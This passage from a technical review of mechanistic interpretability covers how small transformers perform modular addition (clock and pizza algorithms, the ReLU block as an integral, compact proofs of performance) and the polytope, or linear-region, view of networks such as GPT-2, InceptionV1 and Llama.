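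Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, studied a one-layer transformer with ordinary trained attention that adds modulo 113. They concluded that it adds the angles of the two points using the identity

cos(k(a + b)) = cos ka cos kb − sin ka sin kb

and its counterpart for the sine. Later authors call this the clock algorithm. Its score for answer c is a sum of terms cos(k(a + b − c)), one per frequency, each of which reaches its maximum of 1 at the correct answer. A formula of this form with five frequencies explained 95% of the variance in the model's scores. Removing those frequencies from the model reduced its accuracy to chance, while removing all the others slightly improved its performance.

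The model needs several frequencies because a single one separates the answers poorly. With modulus 59 and one frequency, the closest wrong answer scores 0.994, against 1 for the right answer. The main model that Yip and colleagues analysed uses the frequencies 12, 18, 21 and 22. If all four are weighted equally, the best wrong answer has an average score of 0.47.

The clock algorithm multiplies a function of a by a function of b. Unlike trained attention, constant attention can only average, so it can't do this multiplication. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, found that models with constant attention use a different method, which places a and b on a circle and starts from the midpoint between them. On a clock face, the pairs 10 and 3, 11 and 2, and 12 and 1 all add up to 1, and their midpoints lie on one line through the centre. Each sum has its own line, so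 the model can find the sum from the slice of the disc that contains the midpoint, which is why the method is called the pizza algorithm.

This method fails for numbers on opposite sides of the circle. The midpoint of 1 and 7 is the centre of the clock, as is the midpoint of 2 and 8, although the sums are 8 and 10. In the pizza algorithm's score, each term has an extra factor for the midpoint's distance from the centre:

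|cos(k(a − b)/2)| cos(k(a + b − c))

With modulus 59, no two numbers are exactly opposite on a circle, but the factor still falls to 0.027 for the pairs closest to opposite. Zhong and colleagues reduced the embeddings of a constant-attention model to one circle at a time and compared its scores with both formulas. The pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance and the clock formula about 75%. Accuracy rose from 32.8% with one circle to 91.4% with three, because pairs that are nearly opposite on one circle are usually not opposite on another.

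Neither account fully explained the ReLU block. Nanda and colleagues described most neurons as products of sines and cosines, without explaining how max(0, z) produces a product. Zhong and colleagues came closer by noting that |cos t| − |sin t| stays within 0.17 of cos 2t, and that ReLU neurons can easily compute absolute values. For a similar network without attention, they listed the weights of 44 neurons that serve one circle and plotted the neurons' combined output, which closely follows a cosine. They left open why 44 irregular terms add up to a cosine.

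### From circles to a sum over neurons

Yip and colleagues answered this by rewriting each neuron's weights as a wave with a size and a phase. Let s = k(a + b)/2 and u = k(a − b)/2. Averaging the two points gives

½(cos ka + cos kb) = cos u cos s

½(sin ka + sin kb) = cos u sin s

The midpoint is therefore at angle s, or directly opposite if cos u is negative. The correct answer is at angle 2s, so the ReLU block has to double the angle.

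In the main model, one frequency accounts for more than 96% of the variance in most neurons' pre-ReLU values, and for more than 98% of the variance in their output weights. The input and output frequencies almost always match, so the neurons fall into groups, one for each frequency. Within a group, neuron i responds to the number a in proportion to cos(ka + φᵢ), where φᵢ is its input phase. By the same averaging, its pre-ReLU value is proportional to

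cos u cos(s + φᵢ)

Neuron i's effect on the score for c is proportional to cos(kc + ψᵢ), where the output phase ψᵢ is almost exactly 2φᵢ. The phases are spread fairly evenly around the circle.

For any r that is not negative, ReLU(rz) = r ReLU(z). The size of cos u can therefore move outside the ReLU, while its sign stays inside. One group contributes

|cos u| Σᵢ wᵢ ReLU(± cos(s + φᵢ)) cos(kc + 2φᵢ)

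where wᵢ combines the sizes of the neuron's input and output weights.

### The integral

The sum has the form of a schoolbook estimate of the area under a curve. Each neuron is a rectangle with width wᵢ, and its height is the value of the curve at φᵢ. With many narrow rectangles, the sum approaches a multiple of

∫ ReLU(cos(s + φ)) cos(kc + 2φ) dφ

over a full turn, from −π to π. To evaluate it, let θ = s + φ. The second factor becomes cos(2θ + kc − 2s), which equals

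cos(kc − 2s) cos 2θ − sin(kc − 2s) sin 2θ

The limits can stay at −π and π because everything repeats after a full turn. ReLU(cos θ) is symmetric around θ = 0, so its product with sin 2θ integrates to zero. It also equals cos θ between −π/2 and π/2 and zero elsewhere. What remains is cos(kc − 2s) times

∫ cos θ cos 2θ dθ = ½ ∫ (cos θ + cos 3θ) dθ = ½ (2 − 2/3) = 2/3

with both integrals running from −π/2 to π/2. Since 2s = k(a + b), the result is

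(2/3) cos(k(a + b − c))

If cos u is negative, the ReLU contains −cos θ, which is cos(θ + π). Shifting θ by π changes 2θ by a full turn, so the result is the same.

The output phase has to be 2φᵢ. If it were φᵢ, the same calculation would give ±(π/2) cos(kc − s), which compares c with half the sum instead of the full sum.

Zhong and colleagues' approximation is a coarse version of this integral. Their example circuit is equivalent to eight neurons with evenly spaced phases and equal weights. At the correct answer, the integral is 0.667, but a sum of eight rectangles can be as high as 0.785. With sixteen rectangles, the maximum falls to 0.693. The trained model has well over a hundred neurons for a typical frequency, and if their phases were evenly spaced and their weights equal, the error would be below 0.1%. Yip and colleagues measured an error of 3% to 5% of the integral's average size,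 so most of it must come from uneven phases and weights.

### Why the cost of checking matters

The team computed those errors by evaluating the sum for every possible input. This check confirms that the approximation is good, but it doesn't test whether anyone understands the block, because someone who knew nothing about circles or phases could run it on any function.

Yip and colleagues therefore used a test from *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024). The test turns an explanation into a program that uses a model's weights to compute a guaranteed bound on its performance. A good explanation lets the program skip work. For example, if a component treats a thousand inputs alike, the program can check them together. An explanation is better if its program needs fewer steps for the same bound, or gives a tighter bound in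 the same number of steps. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes this as optimising directly for accuracy and simplicity.

Gross and colleagues developed the method on 151 attention-only transformers that find the largest of four numbers. Running a model on every input takes about 2⁴⁷ arithmetic operations and gives its exact accuracy, which averages 99.92%. A proof that uses the separate roles of the QK and OV circuits takes about 2²⁵ operations and guarantees at least 95.3% accuracy. A proof that relies on more of the explanation takes about 2²¹ operations but guarantees only 70.2%. The guarantee is weaker because the proof must assume that everything the explanation leaves out lowers accuracy as much as possible, and these assumed errors compound from one component to the next.

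Running all 3,481 inputs through one 128 × 512 matrix in the addition model's ReLU block takes about 228 million multiplications. This is easy for a model this small, but a language model with a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens has 16 billion possible two-token prompts. Using the integral to check the block takes much less computation. The curve being integrated never has a slope steeper than 2, so at a distance x from φᵢ the neuron's rectangle is wrong by at most 2x. Adding up these errors over all the rectangles gives one bound for every a, b and c, in a number of steps proportional to 512 + 59. A further term covers output phases that are not exactly double the input phases.

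| Frequency | Actual relative error | Provable bound |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.05 | 0.70 |
| 18 | 0.03 | 0.49 |
| 21 | 0.05 | 0.54 |
| 22 | 0.03 | 0.48 |

Replacing the integral with zero would give a relative error of 1, so the bounds are better than no explanation, but they are about 10 to 16 times larger than the actual errors. They are loose because the proof does not account for cancellation between the errors of different rectangles, and many of these errors cancel in the trained model.

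The bounds also cover only the largest part of the calculation, leaving out the biases, the residual connection around the block and the weaker frequencies within each neuron. The proof therefore does not guarantee that the model gives the right answers. Yip and colleagues list a complete bound as future work.

### How many of the models fit

In 100 of the 151 models, the main input and output frequencies match for every neuron except those dominated by a constant. In another 27, they differ for fewer than 10 of the 512 neurons. The team ran the remaining checks only on these 100 models. The phase doubling holds closely at every frequency in 78 of them, and 54 pass the team's test for evenly spread phases.

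The 100 models have 358 frequencies in total. For 295 of these (82%), every error the team measured was below 0.1, and the median provable bound was 47% of the integral's average size. The integral therefore describes most of the models well, but it doesn't hold for every training run, and the results provide little information about the 51 models that failed the first check.

### Why the clock formula fits better

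The derivation predicts that the scores follow the pizza formula, which includes the factor |cos u|. But that formula explains only 86% of the variance in the main model's scores, while the clock formula, which lacks this factor, explains 98%.

To resolve this, Yip and colleagues split the ReLU in two:

ReLU(z) = |z|/2 + z/2

At a neuron's main frequency, the z/2 half integrates to zero, so the |z|/2 half produces the entire result. When the team kept only the |z|/2 half of every neuron, the pizza formula explained 99% of the variance and the clock formula 85%. The absolute value therefore carries out the pizza algorithm, and something else in the block makes up for that algorithm's weakness.

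That something is a smaller wave in each neuron's input. Across all the models, about 84% of neurons have their second-largest component at twice the main frequency, usually with a phase of about 2φᵢ + π. Averaged over the two numbers, it is proportional to

−cos(k(a − b)) cos(k(a + b) + 2φᵢ)

The z/2 half is linear and passes this wave on unchanged. Multiplying by the output weight and integrating gives

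−(π/2) cos(k(a − b)) cos(k(a + b − c))

For numbers on opposite sides of the circle, cos(k(a − b)) is close to −1, so this term supports the correct answer exactly where the pizza term vanishes. If it is a quarter as large as the pizza term, the overall factor is |cos u| − ¼ cos 2u, which stays between 0.25 and 0.75 instead of ranging from 0 to 1. The scores then depend less on a − b and look more like those of a clock.

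Zhong and colleagues had already found an algebraically identical term, which they called an accompanying pizza. They considered it unimportant because their model still answered 99.7% of inputs correctly without it. Both findings can be true, since a term can change the scores considerably without changing which answer scores highest.

The pizza algorithm's weakness comes from the averaging, not from ReLU. Constant attention adds a and b before any neuron can treat them differently, so each neuron has the same phase for both. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) considers a ReLU network without attention in which each neuron has independent random phases for a and b, and an output phase equal to their sum. It proves that the probability of a correct answer approaches 1 as the number of neurons grows. A neuron's average contribution is 4/(3π²) times cos(k(a + b − c)), with no factor that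 depends on a − b. Yip and colleagues' doubled phase is the special case in which the two input phases are equal. *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (2026) measures separate phases for the two numbers in trained 256-neuron networks that add modulo 97.

### When the model can train its attention

Zhong and colleagues also trained models that mix constant and ordinary attention. Each attention weight is α times the usual softmax weight plus (1 − α) times a constant. They call α the attention rate, which is 0 for constant attention and 1 for ordinary attention. Yip and colleagues' summary reverses this scale.

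Two measures distinguish the algorithms. Gradient symmetricity compares a score's derivatives with respect to the embeddings of a and b. If the model uses only the sum of the embeddings, the two derivatives are identical and the measure is 1. Distance irrelevance measures how little the correct answer's score depends on a − b, and is low for the pizza algorithm. A typical model with constant attention had a gradient symmetricity of 0.99 and a distance irrelevance of 0.17, compared with 0.33 and 0.85 for a typical model with ordinary attention.

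As the attention rate rose, the trained models switched from the pizza algorithm to the clock algorithm. Wider models switched at a higher rate, which Zhong and colleagues attribute to the greater capacity of their linear layers. At a width of 1,024, they found the pizza algorithm in a model with ordinary attention, after several attempts. So trainable attention alone does not determine which algorithm a model learns. These results cover only networks that arrange numbers in circles, which made up 34% of the one-layer models that solved the task.

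A later paper, *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025), disputes that there are two algorithms. It compares networks with constant attention, trained attention and no attention. In all three, a single-frequency wave for each input number describes most first-layer neurons well, and the description improves as the networks get wider. The number of frequencies grows only with the logarithm of the modulus. The paper presents clocks and pizzas as two versions of one strategy, in which each frequency narrows down the possible answers and the frequencies together single out one.

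Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, go further and argue that the clock does not occur naturally. They trained 703 models of each kind and found that neurons usually have nearly equal phases for a and b, whether or not the attention is trainable. They also examined a clock model published by Zhong and colleagues and found that, for a group of neurons with the same frequency, two dimensions captured more than 99% of the variance in the pre-ReLU values, and the points formed the same disc as in a pizza model.

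This is good evidence that the ReLU block receives similar inputs in both cases, but not that the whole models are the same. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues compared models with constant and trained attention statistically and found a "very strong difference" in gradient symmetricity. They also report that some neurons receive an additional wave that depends directly on a + b when attention is trained, and conclude that attention acts as a weak nonlinearity.

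The circles also appear in models trained on other tasks with trained attention. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) extends the analysis to a ReLU transformer that multiplies modulo a prime. Modulo a prime, every nonzero number is a power of one fixed number, so multiplying two numbers means adding their exponents, and the waves are functions of the exponent.

The integral may therefore describe much of what the ReLU block does even in models with trained attention, although Yip and colleagues proved their bounds only for constant attention, and their derivation depends on equal weights. If a head gives weights of 0.6 and 0.4 to points at 0° and 90°, the average lies at 34° instead of 45°, and a block that doubles the angle produces 67° instead of 90°. In a trained model these weights change with a and b, so a complete explanation must also include how attention sets them.

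## Linear regions as units of meaning in GPT-2

Yip and colleagues explained their ReLU block with waves and phases, without needing to list its linear regions. Black, Sharkey and colleagues (2022) argued in *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* that the regions, which they call polytopes, should be the basic unit of explanation. They tested the idea on GPT-2 Small and on InceptionV1, an image classifier studied by many interpretability researchers.

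Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. One neuron in InceptionV1 responds to dog noses and metal poles, and one in GPT-2 Medium responds to commas in lists and to adjectives such as "small" and "tired". Researchers usually address this by looking for directions, which are weighted combinations of neurons. On this view, the direction of an activation vector carries its meaning, and its length shows how strongly that meaning is present. But if a layer represents more features than it has dimensions, their directions can't all be perpendicular, so the features interfere with one another.

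### The argument for regions

Black and colleagues' second objection to directions is that scaling a vector can change what later layers do with it. The block that computes XOR, f(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(x₁) + ReLU(x₂) − 2 ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1), is an example. Along the direction (1, 1), its output is 0.6 at (0.3, 0.3), 1 at (0.5, 0.5), 0 at (1, 1) and −2 at (2, 2). Doubling the input to a linear map would double its output, but this output rises, then falls and changes sign, because the third neuron switches on past (0.5, 0.5).

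The map is fixed inside a region, so a given step changes the output by the same amount wherever in the region it starts.

Neighbouring regions also have similar maps, since they normally differ by one neuron and so by one term of the matrix W₂ diag(s) W₁. If 1,000 neurons are on and their terms are equally large and mutually perpendicular, switching one neuron changes the matrix by about 3% of its size, and switching 100 changes it by about 32%. The argument fails if a neuron has unusually large weights, because switching it would change the map a great deal.

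Black and colleagues therefore measure the distance between regions by Hamming distance, the number of entries in which two activation patterns differ. *Unsupervised Representation Learning via Neural Activation Coding* (2021) describes this as the minimum number of regions that a path between the two inputs must cross. *Max-Affine Spline Insights into Deep Generative Networks* (2020) points out that regions that touch only at an edge or a corner differ in more than one entry. In the XOR block, the region where no neurons are on and the region where neurons 1 and 2 are on touch only at (0, 0), and their patterns differ in two entries.

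A single region is too small to serve as a feature, so Black and colleagues propose using groups of nearby regions with similar maps instead. They predict that a direction with several meanings passes through several such groups, each with one meaning. They also expect more region boundaries between inputs that differ in meaning than between similar inputs. If an activation is scaled, they expect its meaning to change where it crosses many boundaries.

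### On and off in GPT-2

GPT-2 does not have linear regions in the strict sense, because it uses the smooth activation function GELU instead of ReLU. GELU multiplies a neuron's input z by Φ(z), the probability that a standard normal random number is below z. It gives 0.054 at z = 0.1 and −0.046 at z = −0.1, whereas ReLU gives 0.1 and 0. Black and colleagues counted a neuron as on above its threshold and off below it, so two nearly identical states can get opposite entries in the pattern. GPT-2 applies similar but not identical maps to inputs with the same pattern.

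A 2018 extension by Balestriero and Baraniuk replaces each 0 or 1 in the pattern with a number in between. GELU fits this description well, because its output is a weighted average of z and 0, with weights Φ(z) and 1 − Φ(z). At z = 0.1, for example, the neuron is 54% on. But these weights vary continuously, so two different inputs almost never share a map. The soft version therefore loses the exact invariance that made regions attractive, for much the same reason that softmax attention has no regions.

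### Clusters of activation patterns in GPT-2 Small

To look for groups of regions with a single meaning, the team ran GPT-2 Small on text from the Pile, a large public collection. They clustered the activations of its feed-forward blocks with HDBSCAN, an algorithm that finds dense groups of points. In the online discussion of the work, Sharkey explained that they took six tokens from each sequence of 1,024, skipped the first 100 positions, and used all 3,072 neurons of a block. The researchers read the examples in each cluster and judged most clusters to have a single meaning. In later layers, for example, they found clusters for DNA strings and for particular emotional states.

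They repeated the analysis with activation patterns, using Hamming distance, and again found interpretable clusters. One cluster in early layers grouped "http" with "https", and one in later layers contained synonyms for groups of patients in medical trials. Patterns covering the last three to five blocks produced clusters for references to figures and tables, decimal points in numbers, and spans of time. They were less sure about another cluster, which they labelled, with a question mark, as words followed by commas.

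Black and colleagues found it mildly surprising that patterns work so well, since a pattern records only which side of its threshold each neuron is on. They argue that a pattern retains much of the information in the original vector of 768 numbers because its 3,072 inequalities confine that vector to a small part of the space.

The clusters are weak evidence that linear regions in particular are units of meaning. Black and colleagues themselves expect any algorithm that groups sufficiently close activations to find clusters with one meaning. A commenter on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety research, similarly found it unsurprising that a model gives similar examples similar representations. Stronger evidence would be a finding that how far activations extend along a single polysemantic direction is enough to separate its different meanings into different ranges. Clustering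 all 3,072 neurons at once does not test this.

### Sixty-four directions in the same model

The team also compared the clusters with directions. They applied non-negative matrix factorisation to activations from layer 4 of GPT-2 Small. This method approximated each activation as a weighted sum of the same 64 directions, with no negative weights. They measured the angle between each direction and each activation, and checked which clusters the best-matching activations belonged to.

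Most of these directions had a single meaning, whereas under a strong version of the polytope view even they should cross many boundaries and change meaning as they do. The same procedure found such directions in InceptionV1. Black and colleagues concluded that some directions keep their meaning across all the regions of a layer because the maps in those regions are similar enough.

This result favours directions, but it does not settle whether scale matters. An angle does not depend on an activation's length, and the team examined only the activations closest to each direction. Testing for an effect of scale would require comparing short and long activations that point the same way.

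### Boundaries between image classes

The team tested the prediction about boundary density only on InceptionV1. For pairs of images, they took the activations entering a given layer and compared the patterns in all layers from there to the output. The Hamming distance between two patterns, which is the number of neurons that differ, depends partly on how far apart the two activations are, and images of different classes tend to be further apart. They therefore divided the Hamming distance by the ordinary distance between the activations.

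Boundaries were denser between images of different classes than between images of the same class. The difference was small but statistically significant (t = −14.7, p = 3.8 × 10⁻⁴⁶), and it grew in layers closer to the output. Black and colleagues attribute this growth to the kind of features each layer represents. Two pictures of dogs can contain different lines and curves, which matter in early layers, but both show fur and a dog's face. In an untrained network, boundaries were no less dense within a class than between classes.

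The p-value is small enough to rule out chance, but the difference may still be small. When the team moved gradually from one image's activation to another's in an early layer, boundary density peaked in the intermediate stretch where the predicted class changed most, though they call this trend relatively weak. *On polytopes*, a later blog post, describes a similar finding by another group that boundaries are dense around the training examples early in training and between classes later.

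### Scaling an activation

The last test, also on InceptionV1, had mixed results. The team multiplied a hidden activation by different factors and recorded the boundary density and the predicted class. Density peaked about halfway between the original activation and zero. Boundaries formed a kind of shell around the origin in every direction the team examined, including random ones. The untrained network had no such peak, but it is a poor comparison because it gave the same output for every input.

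When Black and colleagues scaled activations up, the activations crossed fewer and fewer boundaries between linear regions, yet the predicted class often changed. For example, the model then classified a picture of a cougar as a cheetah. They had expected such changes to occur where boundaries were dense. They concluded that the boundaries mark only the lower end of the range of lengths over which a direction keeps its meaning.

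The predicted class can change without any neuron switching. Suppose that within one region two classes have scores of 2 + t and 1 + 1.5t, where t is the scaling factor. The first class wins at t = 1 by 3 to 2.5, and the second wins at t = 3 by 5.5 to 5, although the affine map is the same at both points. The argument for regions as units of meaning therefore depends on treating the map and the prediction as closely related, even though a fixed map doesn't guarantee a fixed prediction.

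Normalisation makes this test less relevant to GPT-2, because scaling up the whole residual vector cannot switch any neurons in the next feed-forward block. Later blocks can still respond differently, because the block's output does not grow with the stream. If the stream has length 10 and the block adds a vector of length 5, quadrupling the stream reduces the ratio of the added vector's length to the stream's from one half to one eighth. Strengthening one feature while the others stay constant changes the residual vector's direction, which can switch neurons in the next block.

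A commenter asked whether normalisation would therefore push models towards meaningful directions instead of meaningful regions. Sharkey agreed this was reasonable. He added that the two descriptions are nearly equivalent when every boundary passes through the origin, because the regions then extend outwards without limit.

### The objection that every network has regions

Every ReLU network is piecewise linear, even one with random weights. The same commenter argued that the existence of linear regions therefore can't be evidence for the polytope view. That view needs evidence that regions are a more natural way to understand what the network computes.

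Sharkey had argued that a network can have both meaningful directions and meaningful regions, and that regions matter only for what a perfectly linear model cannot explain. The commenter replied that researchers who study directions do not assume that the network is linear. They look for meaningful directions on both sides of a nonlinearity and ask how the nonlinearity turns one set into the other. In their account of modular addition, for example, Yip and colleagues explain, without describing any single region, how the ReLU block doubles an angle.

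The untrained InceptionV1 also has regions, but its boundaries are not concentrated between classes, so training affects where boundaries lie. This partly answers the objection, since it means regions are informative about learning. It does not show that they describe a network better than directions do.

It is also unclear how to combine regions. If 20 features can each be present or absent, 20 directions are enough to describe every combination, but giving each combination its own cluster would require 2²⁰ clusters, or about a million. Another commenter asked how regions could capture what all sunny-day photos have in common, and then add it to a photo of a duck. Sharkey called this one of the major questions to answer before polytopes can be really useful. Black and colleagues suggest looking for directions in the space of activation patterns, where a direction would be a set of neurons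 that tend to switch together.

Beren Millidge, a co-author, later moved towards the rival view that networks represent features almost entirely as directions. He argues for it in *Deep learning models might be secretly (almost) linear*, a post he describes as speculative.

### Attention between the blocks

Black and colleagues developed their argument for networks made only of feed-forward layers. With ReLU, the activation pattern across several such layers determines a single affine map from the first to the last. In GPT-2, an attention block separates consecutive feed-forward blocks, so two tokens can activate the same neurons in the last three feed-forward blocks and still undergo different overall maps. This happens when the attention heads in between give them different weights or bring in different information.

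This affects the clusters built from several blocks, which group tokens that switch similar sets of neurons. Such tokens do not necessarily undergo similar transformations. One of the open questions Black and colleagues list is how to describe regions when attention makes activations "interact multiplicatively across sequence positions".

### Counting patterns in a two-layer transformer

The pattern counts in *Polymorphism Is Rotation* show that a list of regions compresses little, even for a tiny model with real ReLU neurons. The transformer has two layers, 104,448 parameters and 256 neurons in each feed-forward block. At every position in a sequence of three kinds of brackets, it outputs the current token, the number of open brackets, and whether the sequence is valid so far.

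| Block | Samples | Distinct patterns | Samples per pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 220,738 | 67,313 | 3.3 |
| Second | 220,738 | 145,834 | 1.5 |

At least 70,930 of the patterns in the second block occurred only once. If there were fewer, the total would exceed the dataset's 220,738 samples, because every other pattern occurred at least twice. For a large share of the data, identifying the region therefore identifies the individual sample.

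Writing out all the maps would take far more space than writing out the block's weights. The residual stream has 64 dimensions, so each map is a matrix of 4,096 numbers. The block has only 32,768 weights, so eight maps already take up as much space as the block, and all 145,834 would take up about 18,000 times as much.

The first feed-forward block converts an average computed by attention into one of nine depth values and flags unmatched closing brackets. A handwritten version of the algorithm needed 15 neurons, but the trained model uses all 256 in each block. The paper calls this a "distributed quantisation", meaning that many neurons together divide a quantity into steps and no small group does so alone.

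Black and colleagues expected huge numbers of regions and proposed grouping them, which is consistent with these counts. With this many regions, though, the grouping has to provide nearly all the compression, and the ReLU network doesn't determine which differences between patterns to ignore. *Are All Linear Regions Created Equal?*, by Gamba, Chmielewski-Anders and colleagues, similarly cautions that using region counts to measure a network's capacity assumes that every region contributes something relevant to learning.

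### Broader regions

One way to get larger regions is to ignore most neurons. In *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) apply this idea to sparse autoencoders, which are wide networks trained to reproduce another model's activations with only a few neurons on at a time. They argue that the inputs that activate one neuron may cover several concepts, while a full activation pattern can be too specific, so they use the set of inputs for which a few chosen neurons are all on, regardless of the rest.

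On a set of photographs, the best single neuron for recognising tench, a kind of fish, had an F1 score of 0.446. F1 combines the share of selected examples that are correct with the share of all correct examples that are selected, and has a maximum of 1. Requiring five neurons to be on together raised the score to 0.768. For one-star Yelp reviews, requiring three neurons raised the score only from 0.541 to 0.590. Each additional neuron excludes some wrong examples but can also exclude correct ones, so larger combinations are not always better.

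Combinations of active ReLU neurons also can't pick out every concept exactly, because any set defined by several neurons being on is convex, meaning that it contains every point on the line segment between any two of its members. For example, no such combination can exactly match a concept that includes the points 1 and 3 on a line but not 2.

Zhang and colleagues also examined 36 sparse autoencoders trained on activations from Gemma-2-2B, a Google language model. For each initial letter, they found the neuron with the smallest set of activating tokens that covered 70% of the tokens starting with that letter. This set closely matched the letter in only 5% of cases. The set for "b" also included "getBean" and "listBox", which suggests a concept closer to "b near the start". These regions belong to the autoencoder, so they describe Gemma's activations but don't show how its feed-forward blocks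 transform them.

Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026), in *From Directions to Regions*, dispense with neuron boundaries altogether and fit regions to the data. Other researchers define regions by the token that a model predicts from a hidden state, but this method needs no labels. It models the residual-stream vectors of Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B as a mixture of Gaussian clouds:

x = μₖ + Wₖz + noise

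Here μₖ is the centre of region k, the columns of Wₖ are ten directions along which vectors in that region vary, and z gives a vector's position along those directions. Each vector is therefore described by a region and an offset within it. The team trained models with about 1,000, 8,000 and 32,000 regions on 100 million activations each. The method does not require ReLU, and neither language model uses it.

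Some regions cover a broad theme such as film genres, while others cover a single word such as "National" in different contexts. In the models with 8,000 regions, 61% of the regions tested shared a theme with at least one of their three nearest neighbours. This pattern resembles Black and colleagues' idea that a feature is a group of nearby regions, but here the regions come from where activations are common, not from where neurons switch on or off.

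Shafran and colleagues also tested whether the regions correspond to information the model uses. In one benchmark, a method must find the part of a hidden state that represents a fact, such as a city's continent, so that changing that part changes the model's answer to match. On the continent task in Gemma-2-2B, the Gaussian regions scored 85.7%, compared with 71.7% for a sparse autoencoder and 84.2% for a leading method trained with labelled examples. Using only the regions' centres gave about the same result.

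For multiple-choice questions, the method had to find the model's internal pointer to the position of the right answer. Accuracy fell from 80% to 39% when the team removed the directions within each region and kept only the centres. Knowing which region a vector was in had been enough to identify the continent, but the model also relied on directions inside the region for the answer's position.

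## Counting linear regions in Llama-type models

Black and colleagues had no way to include attention in their account of linear regions. *Characterizing Large Language Model Geometry Helps Solve Toxicity Detection and Generation* (Balestriero, Cosentino and Shekkizhar, 2024) includes it through a single number, the intrinsic dimension of attention's output. When this number is higher, attention could send a token to more of the feed-forward block's regions. *Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Cosentino and Shekkizhar, 2024) uses the same number to explain why worked examples in a prompt help a model answer correctly.

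### The intrinsic dimension of attention's output

A head's output is an average of value vectors, with positive weights that sum to 1. It therefore lies in their convex hull, the smallest convex set that contains them. Two vectors give a line segment and three give a triangle. Since a layer adds the outputs of its heads, the total lies in the set of all sums of one point from each head's hull. If two heads each average two vectors, this set is usually a parallelogram, which has two dimensions.

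Balestriero and colleagues prove that the dimension of this set is at most the number of nonzero attention weights, added up over all heads. Softmax gives every visible token a positive weight, so this bound is always the number of heads times the number of tokens so far, whatever the text says. To get a number that depends on the text, they count only the weights above a threshold ε:

ID(t) = Σₕ (number of positions j ≤ t where head h has aₜⱼ > ε)

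The threshold ε is a tenth of the largest attention weight in the same head. A head with weights of 0.6, 0.3, 0.08 and 0.02 has a threshold of 0.06, so it adds 3 to the count. A head that spreads its weight evenly over 1,000 tokens adds 1,000.

The thresholded count measures how widely attention spreads and is not strictly a dimension. Llama 2 7B has 32 heads per layer, so 200 tokens above the threshold in each head would give a count of 6,400, more than the 4,096 entries in its residual vectors.

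### How many regions attention could reach

The central proposition states that the number of feed-forward regions within reach of attention's output grows exponentially with the intrinsic dimension. It rests on the formula for the number of regions that n hyperplanes create, which also holds for a flat slice through the space if d is the dimension of the slice. For a block with 100 neurons, the maximum grows as follows:

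| Dimensions of the slice | Maximum number of regions |
|---|---|
| 1 | 101 |
| 2 | 5,051 |
| 3 | 166,751 |
| 10 | 1.9 × 10¹³ |
| 50 | 6.8 × 10²⁹ |
| 100 | 1.3 × 10³⁰ |

With 100 neurons, adding a second dimension multiplies the maximum number of linear regions by 50, but going from 50 dimensions to 100 less than doubles it, because the neurons have only 2¹⁰⁰ on/off patterns. The growth is therefore exponential only while the dimension is well below the number of neurons.

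Normalisation does not affect this count in Llama. The feed-forward blocks have no biases, so the boundaries between their linear regions stay flat in the residual stream.

A larger problem is that the proposition counts every region that attention could reach. The slice contains all the outputs attention could produce if the value vectors stayed fixed and the weights could take any values. On a real prompt the weights take one set of values, so attention produces one vector per position, and that vector lies in one region. Balestriero and colleagues accept that their result is an upper bound, and that a high bound is necessary but not sufficient for the benefits of longer prompts. *Region Seeding via Pre-Activation Regularization* (2026) makes a similar criticism of region counting in general, that most of the theory concerns whole networks and gives little guidance about the regions near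 the data.

### Llama's blocks are not piecewise linear

The proposition also treats the feed-forward block as a ReLU block. Llama and Mistral, the models in the experiments, use a gated block called SwiGLU:

y = W₂ (SiLU(Gx) ⊙ Ux)

G and U are matrices applied to the same input, ⊙ is entry-by-entry multiplication, and SiLU(z) = z/(1 + exp(−z)) is a smooth function similar to ReLU.

Balestriero and colleagues nevertheless call the affine description exact for language models. They rely on Balestriero and Baraniuk's *From Hard to Soft* (2018), which replaces the 0s and 1s of an activation pattern with numbers between 0 and 1. If a neuron's number is the softmax weight of z against 0, which is exp(z)/(exp(z) + 1), its output is exactly SiLU(z).

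A SiLU neuron therefore does the same calculation as an attention head with two positions, where the scores are z and 0 and the values are also z and 0. The description by regions is exact only in the sense that every input belongs to every region with some probability, so inputs no longer share affine maps, as with GELU.

ReLU approximates SiLU well for neurons far from their thresholds. The gap between the two functions is |z|/(1 + exp(|z|)), which never exceeds 0.28. At z = 5 it is 0.03, less than 1% of the ReLU value. At z = 1 it is 0.27, so SiLU gives 0.73 instead of 1. The quality of the approximation in a trained model therefore depends on how large the entries of Gx typically are.

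Balestriero and Baraniuk's result covers the activation function but not the multiplication by Ux. Queiruga (2026), in *Divine Benevolence is an x^2*, shows what this multiplication does by putting ReLU in place of SiLU. Each active neuron then contributes a product of two linear functions, so the block is piecewise quadratic. Ignoring biases, each output within a region has the form

xᵀQx, with Q = Σᵢ cᵢ gᵢ uᵢᵀ

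The sum runs over the neurons that are on, gᵢ and uᵢ are neuron i's rows of G and U written as columns, and cᵢ is neuron i's weight on that output. The regions still have flat sides, and an analyst can still write down the function on each one, but this takes a d × d matrix for each of the d outputs, whereas a ReLU block needs one matrix for all of them. The Jacobian also changes from point to point within a region.

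Gating changes how efficiently a block can fit curves. In Queiruga's analysis of smooth functions of one variable, doubling the number of neurons cuts the error of a ReLU block to a quarter and the error of a gated block to an eighth. Small trained networks came close to these rates. Queiruga suggests that this may help explain why gated blocks replaced ungated ones in language models. However, the advantage disappeared on a dataset of California house prices.

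Only the pattern of signs in Gx carries over from ReLU models to Llama. The signs change at exact hyperplanes, so the distance from a vector to the nearest boundary can be computed. But a neuron on the negative side still contributes to the output, and the block generally applies different maps to two inputs with the same signs.

### Which current models use ReLU

Most current open models have the same problem. *Solar Open Technical Report* (2026) compares its own model with gpt-oss-120b, Qwen 3, GLM-4.5 and DeepSeek-V3, and identifies SiLU as the only component all five share.

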